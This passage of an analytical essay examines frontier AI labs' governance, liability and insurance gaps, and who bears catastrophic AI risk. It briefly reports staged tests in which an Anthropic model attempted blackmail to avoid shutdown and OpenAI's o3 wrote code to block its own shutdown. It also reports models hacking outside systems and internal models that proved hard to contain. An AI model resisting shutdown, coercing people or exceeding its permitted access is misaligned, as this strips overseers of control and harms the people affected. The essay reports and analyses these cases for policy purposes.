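# Private AI labs as risk-takers: judging gambles that governments and publics bear

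## The companies, the danger and the terms needed to judge them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their day. There are a handful of them, the leading ones are all American, and they set the pace for the rest of the industry. Some of the people who run them say the technology could end in catastrophe, and a few put the chance at ten per cent or more. Most of the loss would then fall on people who own no shares in these companies and have no vote in them. Someone acting for those people therefore has to judge the gamble, whether a legislator, an official, a journalist or occasionally a company director who cares about outsiders. That person needs to know who the companies are, what the danger is, and a few terms that economists use for risks whose losses fall on other people.

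### Who is at the frontier

As of December 2026, the three leading AI companies are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score. Its 17 November ranking (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them at 60. Google's best score had been 50 just three weeks earlier, so the exact order should not be given much weight. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* used slightly older models and a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, on which OpenAI led Anthropic by 166 to 164.

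Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and several Chinese companies are behind these three. The size of the Chinese companies' lag depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its index in October, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 against 58 for the leader. That 12-point gap had been 3 points on the previous version, which relied more on public test questions. The best models that anyone could already download and run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32.

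Google can pay for its models from its advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise money from investors, and have done so on an unprecedented scale. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI the computing power it spends the money on. By November OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion, according to a source quoted in Reuters's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

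Anthropic went public that same month and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at its debut (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026).

Anthropic's prospectus shows $16.3 billion of revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traced the loss to an accounting rule, which required the company to revalue notes that convert into its shares after those shares had risen. By his count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The more important figure for judging its conduct is the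 roughly $800 billion of computing power it has committed to buy, about six times its cash. Anthropic can only pay for that if its future models sell soon.

### Why companies and not states

Governments paid for much of the early research in AI, and universities did most of it. In the 2010s, cutting-edge research became more expensive. Researchers found that models improved fairly predictably when they trained on more data with more computing power. Private companies already had the means to do this: graphics chips that Nvidia had developed for video games, data centres that Google and Amazon had built for search and shopping, and enough money to outbid any university for staff.

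The bet also looked odd at the time. A minister would probably have struggled to defend spending a billion dollars of public money on a machine that predicts the next word of a text. A technology company or a rich investor could try it without asking anyone. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, customers began helping to fund the next model, because the same system that worries safety researchers also drafts letters and writes software. By February 2026 OpenAI counted more than nine million paying business users.

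By contrast, the US government ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It chose the goal, paid the whole cost of about $2 billion (roughly $35 billion at today's prices) and put an Army general, Leslie Groves, in charge. Companies did much of the work as contractors. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government promised to cover its losses. The public had no more say than it has over AI now, since the government kept the project secret even from most of Congress. Still, a president who answered to voters could have stopped it, and no shareholders were waiting for a return. Anthropic's share sale alone raised more than twice what the whole project cost, and the buyers expect a return.

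### Loss of control, misuse and disruption

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Even a system that is not conscious or hostile can cause this if its training gave it an aim its makers did not intend and it is capable enough to keep pursuing that aim when they try to stop it.

The nearest thing to an official account of loss of control is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with over 100 contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, lists evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown as abilities that could lead to loss of control. When the review appeared in February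 2026, its contributors judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control, but they disagreed widely about the future. ASIS, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary that some experts call loss of control implausible. Others think it likely enough to plan for.

The limited evidence comes largely from staged tests. Goldstein describes several in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. In one, an Anthropic model learned it would be shut down and tried to blackmail its creator over an affair. In another, OpenAI's o3 wrote code to block its own shutdown. No model escaped. Like most researchers, I read these tests as evidence that a model can develop an unwanted inclination without anyone asking for it, which is different from being able to act on it in the world. Researchers are still working out how to measure that ability, and *The 2026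 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives assessing loss-of-control risk its own heading among the problems they should work on next.

Misuse is a different danger, in which a person intends harm and the system follows that person's instructions. Goldstein recounts an experiment in which researchers reversed the scoring of a drug-design model so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours, the model had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, without anyone losing control of it. Economic disruption is different again, because no one intends harm and the AI works as it should, but some people lose their jobs because customers buy it.

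The difference matters for judging a lab. Misuse requires an outsider with access to the model, so a lab can reduce it by choosing its customers or filtering their requests. A loss of control could begin inside the lab, with a model the company has never sold, and the dangerous act would then be the decision to train and run it.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if automated systems disrupt the food supply. They can also lose it gradually, through systems far below superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task). Chin, Chiodo and colleagues are probably right that gradual loss is easy to overlook. But their definition is so broad that it includes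 losses that, as they acknowledge, "have existed for a long time", and most of them would be hard to trace to one company's decision. The narrower definition is more useful for judging whether a lab may take a particular gamble.

### Other people's losses: a bank and a lab

Suppose a bank has $10 million of its shareholders' money and $90 million from depositors, and lends all of it to a property developer. The loan has an 80 per cent chance of earning $20 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. Counting everybody's money, the loan loses an average of $4 million (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4). But the shareholders can lose only their own $10 million, because the state will repay the depositors. The shareholders therefore gain an average of $14 million (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14), so the bank makes the loan.

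The shareholders here are *principals*, people on whose behalf someone else acts, and the bank's manager is their *agent*. A *principal-agent gap* is the difference between what the agent does and what the principals would choose if they could see and direct the agent's actions. There would be such a gap if the manager earned a bonus on every new loan and hid the bad ones. An *externality* is an effect of a deal on people outside it, such as the $90 million that taxpayers must pay if the developer fails. *Moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Without the promise of a rescue, the depositors might have asked where their money was going, and the bank might have lent it more carefully.

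The manager in this story acted entirely in the shareholders' interests, but the loan was still bad for everyone else.

At a frontier lab, the investors are the principals and the executives are their agents. The public is outside this arrangement, as the taxpayers were. When one lab's speed adds danger, the part that falls on others can be called the *hazard externality*, and the public bears it. Making executives more obedient to shareholders therefore may not protect the public at all. Disclosure rules also treat investors and the public differently. US law requires a company selling shares to warn buyers about what could hurt their investment, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, counted 94 pages of such risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk, the risk to humanity's survival or future, only briefly. Goldstein (2026) found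 no US federal standards for telling the public about AI safety.

A government is the public's agent, but its officials may care more than voters do about growth or a military lead. It would also probably have to step in after a disaster such as a cyberattack that shut down hospitals, and a lab that expects the state to pay for the clean-up has less reason to prevent the attack.

The comparison with the bank fails for human extinction, because nobody could be rescued from it. A lab's executives would die with everybody else, which gives them a reason for care that the bank's shareholders never had. Moral hazard therefore describes large but survivable disasters better than it describes extinction. The problem with extinction risk is the externality, since an executive bears one eight-billionth of the deaths and may collect a far larger share of the profits.

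Writing about military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling used the term *competition in risk-taking* for a contest in which each side raises a shared danger until one gives way. The side that can tolerate more of the risk may win, even if the other is stronger.

### What an assessor has to find out

With these terms, the judgement breaks up into questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Who decides how fast a lab goes, and who could overrule them?
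2. Who would pay if it went wrong, and how much could the lab itself pay?
3. What do the leaders' stated odds of catastrophe mean, and how far can anyone rely on them?
4. If one lab held back, would someone less careful build the same thing anyway?
5. How much of the danger comes from competition, and how much would remain without it?
6. What have the companies' own promises of restraint achieved?
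7. Can a government steer the companies?
8. Does their risk-taking help their home state to bargain with its rivals?
9. Which rules would return the risk to those who take it?

Power and loss come first because readers can learn a good deal about them from charters, contracts and balance sheets, whatever they believe about the odds. The rules come last because a sensible choice among them depends on everything else. For example, a fine is no use against a company that cannot pay it, and a national limit on the pace of AI development achieves little if a foreign rival really would take over.

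### If catastrophe is unlikely

Many informed people think the danger of losing control of AI is small. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who founded AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for this view. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and objects to treating it like a separate species.

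In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now concede much to the other side. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they deny that capability turns directly into power over the world. Hospitals, courts and firms adopt new tools slowly, which gives people time to notice and repair faults. They also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced fast, and open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. They want society to put more effort into resilience (the capacity to absorb attacks and accidents) and to treat alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) as one defence among several.

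The argument from slow adoption seems to me strongest for harms that have to pass through ordinary institutions. It is weaker for a failure that starts inside a lab, since a lab can use its own new model the day training ends. The rejected papers are also evidence only about the agents tested at that time, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trial as models improve.

If they are right, there is little shared danger, so the stated odds of extinction lose most of their importance, as does any bargaining advantage a state might draw from that danger. Slowing down would look harder to justify, since it would delay real benefits to avert an unlikely disaster. The questions of who decides, who bears the losses and which rules apply would remain almost unchanged. A criminal who uses a model to break into a power grid can do billions of dollars of damage to strangers even if the model never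 escapes anyone's control, and the company that sold access to it keeps the profits.

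## Finding out who decides how fast to go

The chief executive of a frontier lab sets its pace from day to day by deciding how much computing power to put into the next training run, how long to test the resulting model and when to start using it. On paper, other people have authority over the chief executive. Voters choose legislators, legislators write the laws that regulators enforce, regulators can constrain a company's board of directors, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Each is the principal of the next. How much control a principal has in practice depends on what they can see, what they can order and how they can punish disobedience.

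| Principal and agent | What the principal can see | What the principal can order | How the principal can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and legislators | Speeches, votes, news reports | Very little between elections | Vote for somebody else |
| Legislators and regulators | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if necessary | Whatever they can pass as law | Cut budgets, rewrite the agency's powers |
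| Regulators and boards | What the law makes companies report | What a statute already allows | Fines and lawsuits |
| Boards and chief executives | Mostly what executives tell them | Almost anything, including a halt | Dismissal |

In the United States, no regulator tells company boards how fast to develop AI, because Congress has not given any agency that job. The Securities and Exchange Commission checks what companies tell investors, not how fast they develop AI. After a run of safety failures, President Trump had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Officials cannot enforce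 a moral commitment, so for now the boards decide the pace, which makes it important who controls them.

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic had to explain who runs it in order to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes how power is divided between its seven co-founders and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

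The founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute this share. The founders could therefore give away nearly all their ordinary shares and still control the vote. The Class F share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies once used to fend off hostile takeovers.

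Outside shareholders get very little control. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each in the offering that closed on 20 November, after warning buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shares. But the founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion together, more than the public bought.

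The trust has a special share that elects and removes four of the seven directors, while the founders' majority decides the other three seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that only the existing trustees choose new ones, by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. There are five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed. The other four belong to Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former central banker Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

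People with no financial stake have the power to choose most of the board, but the trust has not always used it. In early October, loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. Because the trustees had not filled it, the trust went about five months without a majority. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties.

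It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. Before the share sale, critics worried mainly about investors. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that found a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. loops searched Anthropic's charter for such a power, did not find it, and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which the company had not published. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus and concluded that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of shares, Class E, which votes only on limited matters.

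If Mowshowitz is right, the power to remove the check has passed from investors to the people it is supposed to restrain. This could still be better for the public, since a founder who fears catastrophe may resist pressure that an investment fund would welcome. But it makes the trust a weaker safeguard when the founders themselves are wrong, which seems to be the case it was designed for.

Even an unchallenged trust would be several steps removed from decisions about pace. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, based on the prospectus, that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives decide what to train. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official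 Chris Liddell. But Frazier found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that a decision to release a dangerous model go to the board.

Suppliers have some leverage too. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, in shares that generally have no vote. Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts that govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner found no sign that any of them had used these rights to press Anthropic. Still, a company that depends on a supplier for its next data centre has a reason to listen to that supplier, even if the supplier has no vote.

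### OpenAI before and after November 2023

The board of one frontier lab, OpenAI, has already tried to remove its chief executive. In 2023 a non-profit's board controlled the company and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. On 17 November it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and investors pushed for his return. Four days after the firing, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

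An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than worries about AI safety, led OpenAI's board to fire Altman. The episode is therefore better evidence about power within a lab than about the fight between safety and money that people often describe. The directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company running without its staff, many of whom owned a stake in its success. Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust might face the same problem if they tried to remove a popular founder.

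OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The agreement gives a public official a written commitment to cite, which the White House accord does not.

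Altman, as chief executive, or a substitute still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group assesses it and recommends safeguards. The committee has to step in if it disagrees, so it needs to know enough to judge the decision itself. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to restrain, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote.

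A veto over releases also comes too late for a loss of control that begins inside the lab.

The agreement may not last. One critic told Fortune that if investors disliked the structure when OpenAI came to sell shares, the company might ask the attorneys general to change it. Altman has since delayed the share sale, saying OpenAI first needs to be able to "make confident safety decisions". The delay may well be prudent, but it postpones the kind of detailed disclosure that Anthropic has had to make.

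### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other American labs have simpler arrangements. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have about half of Alphabet's votes because they own shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive and holds most of its votes. Elon Musk runs and controls SpaceX and, through it, xAI.

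Founder control is common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg reported that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share. Investors have little financial reason to object, because such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

For the public, the difference between the labs is smaller than it appears from their legal documents. One person can usually prevail over the board at Meta and SpaceX. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a body with a public mission has the legal power to overrule the chief executive, but no such body is known to have done so with lasting effect. Such a body is still worth having, because legislators can strengthen an existing power more easily than they can create a new one.

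### Warnings that did not get far

A board can only use its powers if someone tells it what is wrong. On 29 September, as Basu recounted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI's staff did their part, and the information may have stopped with management. The account does not establish whether the board's safety committee heard the warnings. If the committee did not hear them, it needs a better source of information, but if it heard them and did nothing, it needs different members.

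On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

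"Many" employees could mean dozens or thousands at companies of this size, so the report is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. The report's claim about unreleased models matters more to an outside assessor, and neither reply disputes it. A legislator who judges the danger by trying the public version of ChatGPT or Claude is testing a weaker system than the one that worries the lab's own staff.

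Executives may also know less and less about what happens inside their own companies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Misbehaviour by those models could undermine that work, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and the company expects that its ability to measure whether they are aligned may decline. It also concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got round some of them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026). This adds a link to the bottom of the chain, where the chief executive is the principal and depends partly on AI systems to report on AI systems.

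### What the public wants

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites both polls, which its author found using an AI agent.

The Pew result is lopsided enough that modest changes in wording would probably not reverse it. But it does not show what people would give up for a slower pace. Someone worried about their job and someone worried about extinction can both answer "too quickly", and they may want different laws. The YouGov figure is harder to use because it combines people who think catastrophe fairly likely with people who think it nearly certain, and "someday" could mean next year or next century. An official could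 fairly conclude from these polls that the public has not asked for greater speed, but not which policy the public wants.

### Whether customers have agreed to the risk

The obvious reply to the polls is that people keep choosing to use the product. OpenAI's business customers pay for it, and many more people use ChatGPT voluntarily. On this view, their behaviour is better evidence than their poll answers, because answering a poll commits them to nothing.

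The reply has some force for risks that fall on the customer. Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice, knowing that it makes mistakes, has accepted the chance of a wrong tax return. But the reply does not apply to the risk from the next model. A customer pays for access to a system that already exists, and the contract gives them no say in how fast the lab builds its successor.

A customer can't do much about that by leaving, either. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. A subscriber paying $20 a month would have supplied one part in 280 million of it. That person could sensibly keep the subscription and vote for a law to slow every lab down, just as a driver can buy petrol and support a limit on exhaust fumes. The subscription gives the subscriber the full benefit of the product and barely changes the danger, whereas the law would bind everybody.

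It is harder to argue that people who never use AI consent to its risks, because they have bought nothing and would still bear a catastrophe. Continuing to live in a society that allows the technology does not show that they consent, though a defender of the labs could say it does. In 1748 David Hume rejected a similar claim, that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared it to saying that a man agrees to obey a ship's captain by staying on board, when someone had carried him there asleep and he would drown if he left. The argument is even weaker for AI, because people can at least emigrate from a country, but they would have nowhere to go to avoid an AI system that nobody can control.

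Anthropic's new shareholders come closest to giving real consent, though only for the risk to their own money. They received a long written warning, chose to buy anyway and will collect the gains if the gamble pays off.

### The public never hired the labs

A more basic objection to calling any of this a chain of principals and agents is that the public never engaged Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything. In the standard definition, which the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave in 1976, a principal has to engage the agent and give it some authority to decide. A company that endangers strangers may wrong them, as a factory may wrong people who drink from the river downstream, but it is not their agent and has not disobeyed their instructions.

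The law mostly supports this objection. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But Delaware law, which governs the company, gives those people no right to enforce that duty. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and in a listed company they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the 20 November closing price, the threshold is about 22,500 shares. Someone whose hospital shut down after an AI-assisted attack would have no standing under that rule.

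OpenAI fits the definition better, because a charity controls it. A charity holds its assets for a public purpose, and a state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf if the charity abandons that purpose. This authority let California's attorney general bargain over the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

The labs also weaken the objection when they claim to act for everyone. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A lab cannot easily claim moral credit for acting on humanity's behalf and also dismiss humanity's wishes as irrelevant. Roman law required people who managed someone else's affairs without being asked, such as a neighbour who mended an absent owner's roof, to take care and do what the owner would probably have wanted. The comparison is imperfect because the absent owner could not be consulted. The public can be,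 and polls suggest that it would ask for the work to slow down.

Even so, the objection is largely right about most of the labs, and it affects the choice of remedy. Better supervision would be the main remedy if a lab were simply the public's disobedient agent, but if it is an outsider imposing risk on the public, the remedy is to limit that risk or charge the lab for it.

The public's true agent is the state. Voters hire legislators, and a large part of a legislator's job is to protect people from dangers they cannot avoid on their own. On this view, the principal-agent gap lies between a public that mostly thinks AI is moving too fast and a government that told the companies to police themselves. The government can penalise a lab when it chooses to, as Nolan's account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

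But voters also care about prices, wages and wars, so a legislator who leaves AI alone may be reflecting their priorities correctly. The case against the state is stronger where voters have a clear view and officials ignore it, and two polls do not establish that for any particular law.

Companies can still be at fault even if the state is too, because a legislature can only respond to dangers it knows about, and the labs have most of the information. If OpenAI's executives did set aside warnings from their own staff, Congress could not have acted on them at the time, because nobody outside the company had seen them.

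## Working out who would pay if it goes wrong

If a company injures strangers, a court can order it to pay them damages. A company that expects to pay for its accidents also has a reason to prevent them, even if its managers don't care about the people who would be hurt. But this only works if the company can afford the damages, and some of the accidents people fear from AI would cost more than any company has.

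### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares at $83 in November can lose at most $8,300. However much harm the company does, its victims cannot take that shareholder's house. Lawyers call this *limited liability*. There is a good reason for it, since few people would put their savings into a business run by strangers if one accident there could ruin them. Courts occasionally make shareholders pay for a company's wrongs, but almost never those of a listed company.

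The company owes whatever the court awards, but it cannot pay more than it has. A company that could not pay in full for the harm it may cause is *judgment-proof*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Shavell (1986) worked out how this changes behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it could cause only $30,000 of damage.

The same reasoning applies to a lab. If a lab is worth W and an accident with probability p would do harm H, the lab's expected loss is p times the smaller of W and H, while society's is p times H. The two losses are equal until the harm exceeds the lab's worth, after which the lab loses nothing more from further harm.

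Suppose a lab is worth $2 trillion and runs a 1 per cent chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster, about two-thirds of what the US economy produces in a year. (For scale, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* put Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, and it reached $1.5 trillion at its debut.) The expected loss to society is $200 billion. The lab bears $20 billion of that, and people outside the company bear the other $180 billion.

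| Harm, at a 1 per cent chance | What the lab expects to lose | What society expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Human extinction | No damages, because no court remains | A 1 per cent chance of everything |

Shavell distinguishes two mistakes that follow. One is to do something too dangerous to be worth doing at all, as when an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In the $20 trillion example, a lab that expected $50 billion of profit from a new model would train it, because that is more than $20 billion. Society would be worse off unless other people gained at least $150 billion from the model.

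The other mistake is to take too little care. Suppose a precaution costs $15 billion and saves society $100 billion by halving the chance of disaster. But if the lab has to pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, the precaution saves the lab only $10 billion, so the lab skips it.

The lab would choose differently under a negligence rule, which makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If reasonable care includes the precaution, spending $15 billion on it frees the lab from all $20 billion of expected damages. Shavell therefore finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence. But a court would have to decide what reasonable care means at a frontier lab, where the best precautions may be a few months old. A careful lab would also owe nothing for the danger that remained, so it would still have too much reason to train the model.

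### A disaster the lab could afford

If the harm is $300 billion, the lab in the example expects to lose as much as society does, so the threat of damages could deter it. Losses this large are no longer far-fetched. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

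However, a lab's market value is mostly a guess about its future profits. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, which would cover less than half of a $300 billion judgment, and it has already promised its suppliers far more than that. It could try to sell new shares to pay the rest, but investors might not want them if its model had just damaged much of the internet. In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets would also usually collect before the victims did.

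A lab's inability to pay for a disaster is worse for the victims than for deterrence. If a $2 trillion company collapses, its shareholders lose $2 trillion, even if the victims recover only a small part of that. Shareholders may even lose more than the value of the harm if customers leave. So a lab can have a strong financial reason to avoid a $300 billion disaster that it couldn't pay for.

Extinction is different because nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. Under the formula, the lab would still owe its full $2 trillion, but its shareholders would be dead and the money would be worthless. A legislator could multiply the damages by a thousand without changing any lab's behaviour.

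### What insurers exclude and what they offer

Insurance could in theory make a lab face the whole cost. An insurer covering the $20 trillion disaster would have to charge at least society's expected loss of $200 billion. But a lab has little reason to buy that policy, since it expects to lose only $20 billion without it. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. Governments could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this can weaken the incentive to take care when insurers cannot see how careful their clients are.

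Nobody is selling such a policy anyway. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially even of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". Lawyers put every danger they can think of into a prospectus because investors can sue over an omission, so the warning is not a forecast of catastrophe. But insurers' behaviour supports the claim about capacity.

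An insurer can cover a million houses because few of them burn down at the same time. Thousands of businesses now run on the same few AI models, so one fault could hit many of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford one AI provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Terrorism and nuclear accidents raised a similar problem, and governments ended up covering part of the risk.

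Insurers are also withdrawing from more ordinary AI risks. More than 60 of them asked US state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation that AI was involved would be enough to remove cover. AIG has also filed for an exclusion but says it has no plans to use it. Many older policies still cover AI because insurers never thought to exclude it.

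Injuries and property damage caused by a faulty AI product mostly remain insurable. But the Geneva Association, an insurers' research group, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy and found cover readily available in 13 of the 112 combinations. A few specialists sell AI cover. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has tested itself. These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client.

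The labs can get somewhat more insurance cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million, one-thousandth of the damage in the $300 billion example. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, which is an insurance subsidiary of their own. A captive may save tax, but the money still comes from the lab unless the captive passes the risk on to outside insurers.

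Labs also limit what their customers can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If a hospital paid $500,000 a year for a model and a fault in the model caused $50 million of damage, the hospital could recover at most $500,000. The cap does not bind patients, who never signed the contract, but they would probably sue the hospital first.

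CSIS concludes that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in practice. That may be true for a hospital or a bank, which might not use a model it cannot insure. It is much less true for a lab deciding how fast to develop AI, because the lab can train a model without an insurer's permission. Insurers' retreat from covering AI may therefore slow customers more than labs.

Taxpayers would probably pay for much of the damage that insurers and labs could not cover, and victims would bear the rest. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls the carelessness that comes from expecting a government bailout *charity hazard*. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that the right kind of insurer could more than offset this by inspecting its clients and refusing to cover reckless ones. That seems plausible, but an insurer would need far more access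 to the labs than insurers have now.

### The break-ins of 2026

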